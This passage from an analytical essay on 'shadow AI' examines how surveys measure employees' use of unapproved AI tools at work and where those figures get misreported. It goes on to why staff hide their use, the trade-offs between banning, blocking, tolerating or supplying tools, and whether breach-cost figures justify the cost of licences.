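Most of these sponsors can expect an alarming number to help sales, but that incentive cannot explain the whole spread, since 1Password shares it with BlackFog and reported little more than half of BlackFog's figure. The wording of the survey questions probably matters as much. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports that only 10% of the Cybernews respondents said their employer strictly prohibited shadow AI, while 23% said there was no official policy and 16% did not know whether there was one. A company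 without a policy has not formally approved any tool, so an employee there whose boss recommended ChatGPT still counts as a shadow user.

1Password may have undercounted the use of unapproved AI tools. Its report notes that people asked about unapproved apps often forget browser-based tools, which include most chatbots.

Lenovo's headline does not match its results. More than 70% of its respondents used AI weekly, and up to a third worked outside IT oversight, so the headline seems to count every weekly user as uncontrolled. Lenovo's sample was also unusually keen on AI. Only 1% said they never used it for work, according to HCAMag's *Shadow AI rises as employees outpace workplace controls*, compared with 27% of the employees Gillespie and colleagues surveyed. IBM's *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?* surveyed only office workers already familiar with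 AI tools, which also raises any estimate of use.

The 44% in the university study is the share who said they broke the rules, which is different from the share who used unapproved tools. An employee can break the rules with an approved tool, for example by pasting in a medical record, and can use an unapproved tool where no rule forbids it. The 44% also includes 13% who said they broke the rules only rarely. KPMG's *Shadow AI is already here* (2025), a brochure for the firm's governance services, nevertheless calls the figure a sign of "a significant prevalence of shadow AI".

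Other figures changed as people repeated them. BlackFog found that 58% of the people who used unapproved tools relied on free versions, which is about 28% of everyone it surveyed. TechRadar's *Is 'Shadow AI' a threat to your business?* reported this as 58% of all workers. A 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn survey of 31,000 knowledge workers found that 75% used generative AI at work and that 78% of those users brought their own tools. That is about 58% of all the workers surveyed, but *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* (2026) reports the 78% as a share of all 31,000.

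Allwork.Space's *90% Of Workers Are Now Using Chatbots* (2025) misstated a finding from a 2025 report by Project NANDA at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The report counted companies, and found regular use of personal AI tools among workers "from over 90% of the companies we surveyed", as quoted in VentureBeat's *MIT report misunderstood*. If ten companies have 1,000 employees each, and 50 people use personal tools at nine of them and nobody does at the tenth, the share of companies is 90% but the share of workers is 4.5%. The MIT researchers also could not have counted workers reliably, because they interviewed representatives of 52 organisations and surveyed 153 senior leaders (Lichtenberg, 2025, *The 'shadow AI economy' is booming*).

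Research institutes and government bodies offer better samples, though they ask slightly different questions. In a representative survey of nearly 10,000 employees in Germany, 64% used AI tools at work but only 20% used them frequently (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026, *Low barriers, high stakes*). Employers had not introduced most of the AI applications that these employees used, according to *Employees Use AI*, a summary from ZEW, the economic research institute where some of the researchers work. These applications were not necessarily unapproved, since an employer may know about a tool it did not introduce and be content with it.

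IAB's *Generative KI in deutschen Betrieben* (2026) reports that 24% of German establishments in a large panel survey said they used generative AI in 2025. The gap between this figure and the 64% in the employee survey does not measure shadow AI, because the employee survey covered all kinds of AI and the panel counts each establishment once, whatever its size. Among the establishments that used generative AI, only 45% had spent money on it in the previous financial year, while staff at 90% used generally available models, according to IAB's *Art des betrieblichen Einsatzes von KI* (2026). Many German employers therefore seem to know that their staff use free tools and to take no further action.

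Estimates of unapproved AI use in Australia depend on whether a survey asks about approval or secrecy. According to The Conversation's *Many Australians secretly use AI at work a new report shows* (2025), the government report *Our Gen AI Transition* (Jobs and Skills Australia, 2025) drew on several studies and found that 21% to 27% of workers, particularly in white-collar industries, used AI behind their manager's back. Salesforce, which sells AI tools to companies, found that 56% of workers who used AI at work used tools their employer had not provided or approved. If 60% of Australian workers used AI, that would be about a third of all workers, some of whom had probably told their manager.

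These surveys suggest a share of a quarter to a half for office staff at large companies. The share of the whole workforce is probably lower. ANU's *Almost half of Australian adults have used Generative AI* (July 2026) reported that 48.6% of Australian adults had ever used generative AI for any purpose. Some of those adults are retired, so the share among workers must be higher, but the figure is hard to reconcile with a workforce in which nearly everyone uses AI every week.

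### Missing tools, deadlines and fear

The simplest reason is that the employer provides no AI tools. In Lenovo's survey, 22% of AI users said this was true of their employer. A 2025 survey by the German industry association Bitkom found that only 23% of companies with 20 to 99 employees provided their own AI tools, compared with 43% of those with 500 or more. BlackFog found that 63% of employees thought it acceptable to use AI without IT oversight if the company offered no approved option.

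Employees don't always like the AI tools their employer supplies. In the Cybernews survey, 52% of employees said their employer had approved or provided AI tools, but only 33% of the people using those tools said they fully met their needs. "Fully" is a high standard, and the figures are reported in Pressat's *The AI approval paradox*, a press release that quotes a seller of AI platforms. The Law Gazette describes a corporate lawyer in the MIT report who preferred a consumer AI product costing $20 a month to the $50,000 contract analysis tool her organisation had installed. Users told the MIT researchers that consumer tools were more flexible and easier to fit into their work, whereas many company systems did not learn or retain information.

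Some employees may not realise they are using the wrong version. BlackFog found that 34% of respondents used free versions of tools their company had approved. An employee who hears that "ChatGPT is allowed" may think a personal account follows the rule, even though the provider may train on what they type. AI features added by updates to software the company already licenses cause similar confusion, because employees get them without looking for a new tool. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), a review of risks to critical infrastructure, lists these features among the common routes for unapproved use.

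Deadlines also push employees toward unapproved tools. In BlackFog's survey, 60% agreed that these tools were worth the security risk if they helped people work faster or meet deadlines. Gillespie and colleagues found that employees under more strain at work used AI more carelessly, with a correlation of 0.31. That accounts for roughly 10% of the variation in careless use between people, so pressure is only part of the explanation. Careless use may also add to the strain, if it creates errors that staff then have to fix in a hurry.

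Managers often know that their staff use unapproved tools. In the Cybernews survey, 57% of the people who used them said their direct manager was aware of it and supported it. In BlackFog's survey, 21% expected their employer to overlook it as long as the work was done on time. Such staff could end up like Ms Wu, the Beijing lawyer whose employer dismissed her for using a tool that her managers had praised. A manager who informally agrees to a tool has usually not read the provider's terms and may have no authority to approve it.

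Some employees use AI to compensate for an obstacle their colleagues don't face. *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025) is an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some of whose companies prohibited generative AI. They described having to choose between breaking the rule and falling behind, and three used AI on a personal laptop to keep it off company devices. One senior participant had ignored other people's unauthorised use several times because the work seemed to improve. A ban without exceptions may therefore burden disabled staff more than others, and in many countries the employer would have to consider whether that is discrimination.

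Fear better explains why employees hide their AI use than why they start. Australian workers told researchers that using AI felt like cheating and that they feared looking lazy. Gillespie and colleagues found that 61% of employees who use AI had avoided revealing it, including 42% who did so at least sometimes. Accounts of the Microsoft and LinkedIn survey differ. *If You're Very Clever, No One Knows You've Used It* cites it for the claim that 53% of employees do not disclose their AI use to their employers, while Canale and Soulis describe a narrower finding, that 52% of people who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks.

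An experiment suggests that the fear is well founded. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers on an online job platform sorted items into categories with the help of AI recommendations. When other people could see how much they relied on the AI, they relied on it less and did worse at the task. Among workers who judged others, three more accepted AI recommendations lowered their opinion of a person slightly more, on average, than one wrong answer did. Freelancers worried about their public profiles may be more cautious than permanent staff, but the result is still awkward for employers, because a licensed tool with a visible log can make people feel watched in a way that a personal account does not.

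### When the employer gains too

Unlike shopping online at work, saving time with an unapproved chatbot may benefit the employer as well as the employee, because the employee can finish a report sooner or do more work in the same day. The employer may lose control of a client's file, but that loss is uncertain, usually invisible and possibly years away.

Employees have much stronger excuses for using unapproved AI tools to do their work than they do for personal browsing. In Siponen and Vance's Finnish study, the excuse that best predicted rule-breaking was that getting the job done matters more than the rule. Hardly anyone could say that about online shopping, but an employee who used a chatbot to meet a client's deadline can say it truthfully, and their manager may agree. This also helps explain why Silic and colleagues found that the threat of punishment did not reduce people's intention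 to use unapproved software.

Senior people use unapproved AI too, so punishing juniors for it looks hypocritical. In the Cybernews survey, 93% of executives and senior managers used unapproved AI. BlackFog found that 69% of presidents and other top executives put speed ahead of privacy or security, compared with 37% of administrative staff. An insurer that dismissed a claims clerk for using an outside chatbot might find that the director who signed the dismissal letter had used one too.

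The benefit to employers is easy to exaggerate, though. Of the AI-using employees in Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 56% said AI had caused them to make mistakes at work, and 72% said they had put less effort into their work because they could rely on it. Arntz and colleagues found that employees whose employer had introduced AI formally perceived larger productivity gains than those who used it informally. They suggest that widespread informal use may do little for productivity where employers have not invested in training and organisation. Employees may also spend the time they save on personal activities, as cyberloafers do with work time.

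Clients are also affected, without having agreed to it. Getting a report to the employer on time doesn't justify putting a client's medical claims into a personal account. Sanctions are therefore easier to defend when they depend on what the employee entered rather than on which tool they used. Using an outside chatbot to polish a published press release deserves a conversation at most, while uploading a client list could deserve a formal warning even if it saved the company a day's work.

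### Banning, blocking, tolerating and supplying

Gillespie and colleagues found that policy-breaking behaviour, such as uploading company information to public tools, was most common among employees whose employer had banned generative AI (67%). The rate was 56% where a policy guided the use of generative AI and 33% where there was no policy. The researchers suggest that outright bans may be ineffective.

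The comparison cannot support that conclusion because it includes only people who use AI. It leaves out employees who obeyed the ban and stopped. Suppose 100 of 1,000 employees under a ban still use AI, compared with 600 of 1,000 at a company with no policy. At the survey's rates, 67 people would misuse it under the ban and 198 without a policy. Employees with a policy also have more rules to break, and a company may have introduced its ban because staff were already careless.

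The same survey suggests that prohibition does deter a fair number of employees. About 27% of employees never used AI at work, and 14% of those, or about 4% of all employees, said one reason was that the tools were not approved or allowed. Only 6% of employees said their organisation had banned generative AI. The 4% and the 6% need not be the same people, since a worker may lack permission without a general ban.

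*Governing Bring Your Own AI* (2026) offers another argument against bans. It models how much risk remains under different kinds of governance and, as quoted by Canale and Soulis, finds that prohibition leaves risk "close to" the level that remains after doing little. This may well be right, but it comes from a model whose inputs the researchers chose, not from measuring what happened at companies that banned AI.

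Samsung's ban is the best-known example. In March 2023 its semiconductor division began letting staff use ChatGPT. According to Korean press reports, employees entered confidential material, including source code and the content of a recorded meeting, at least three times within about 20 days. In May Samsung banned generative AI tools on company devices and internal networks, and warned staff that they could be fired for breaking the rules. It also asked them not to enter company information into these tools on their personal devices, which it could not control.

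Samsung described the ban as temporary while it prepared a secure way to use the technology. That November it unveiled its own AI model, Gauss, which its staff used first. A year later it said that about 60% of the software developers in its consumer devices division regularly used its in-house coding assistant. IBM similarly paired its block on Dropbox with a file service of its own. Samsung did not publish figures on how many staff used outside tools in the six months between the ban and Gauss, or afterwards, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the ban or the replacement worked. Most employers could now provide a replacement much faster by buying company accounts instead of building a model.

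Blocking AI sites stops casual use on the office network and lets an employer show a page that directs people to the approved tool. It doesn't affect AI features inside permitted software or phones on mobile connections. 1Password reports that 43% of its North American respondents used AI apps for work on personal devices. Blocking everything may therefore move prompts from a place where the employer could have scanned them to one where it can't see them. Blocking uploads of particular kinds of data is easier to justify, because staff can still use the tool for the rest of their work.

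Tolerating unapproved tools costs nothing at first and lets the employer learn which ones people find useful. But three-quarters of the people in the Cybernews survey who used unapproved tools said they had shared possibly sensitive information. An employer that tolerates unapproved use for a year will also struggle to discipline anyone for it later, as BT found with informal chat on Teams.

There is little evidence that supplying an approved tool reduces unapproved use, although most writers on the subject recommend it. Arntz and colleagues found that the formal introduction of AI in Germany was associated with more frequent use and more training but did not broaden access. Those who already used AI seem to have used it more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026) reports that at one company that paid for AI tools, only 12 of 412 survey respondents (3%) had used none of them in the past week.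 Staff there had taken up the tools, but the survey did not ask whether they had given up others.

In Gillespie and colleagues' survey, 70% of employees who used AI used free public tools and 42% used tools from their employer, so at least 12% used both. Some of the free use will have been harmless or permitted. An employer could test whether licences reduce the use of outside tools by giving them to randomly chosen teams first, then comparing how often teams with and without licences visit outside AI sites on company computers.

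Although the evidence is thin, supplying an approved tool is the best starting point. It removes the strongest excuse, that there was no approved option, and moves at least some client data to accounts where the provider does not train on it by default. A narrow ban on entering certain data elsewhere is then much easier to defend, because staff have another way to do the job. This only holds if the tool is good enough to use. Otherwise, staff may still turn to unapproved tools, as the lawyer with the $50,000 product did.

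### What breach costs can justify

Sellers of security products often argue for stricter control by citing the cost of data breaches. The usual figure is $670,000, from a 2025 study by IBM, which sells security software and services itself. It is the extra amount that organisations with a lot of shadow AI paid per breach, whatever the cause, compared with those with little or none. Canale and Soulis report it this way, but Journal of Accountancy describes it as the extra cost of a breach caused by shadow AI compared with one caused by approved AI.

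The difference matters because organisations that don't know which AI tools their staff use may also have old software, slow detection and too few security staff, any of which could make a breach more expensive. Similarly, IBM studied only organisations that had suffered a breach, so its finding that one in five had a breach involving shadow AI doesn't mean that a fifth of all companies have lost data this way.

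Even if shadow AI caused the whole difference, the saving would cover only a small part of the cost of licences. Suppose the imaginary insurer has a 10% chance of a breach each year. Eliminating shadow AI would then save it an average of $67,000 a year, assuming that breaches became cheaper but no less frequent. Licences for its 20,000 employees at $20 a month each would cost $4.8 million a year. Fewer breaches and retained clients would increase the saving, but IBM's figure does not measure either.

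The licences seem easier to justify by the working time they save. A $240 annual licence pays for itself if it saves an employee six hours a year, valued at $40 each, provided the employee spends those hours on something useful.
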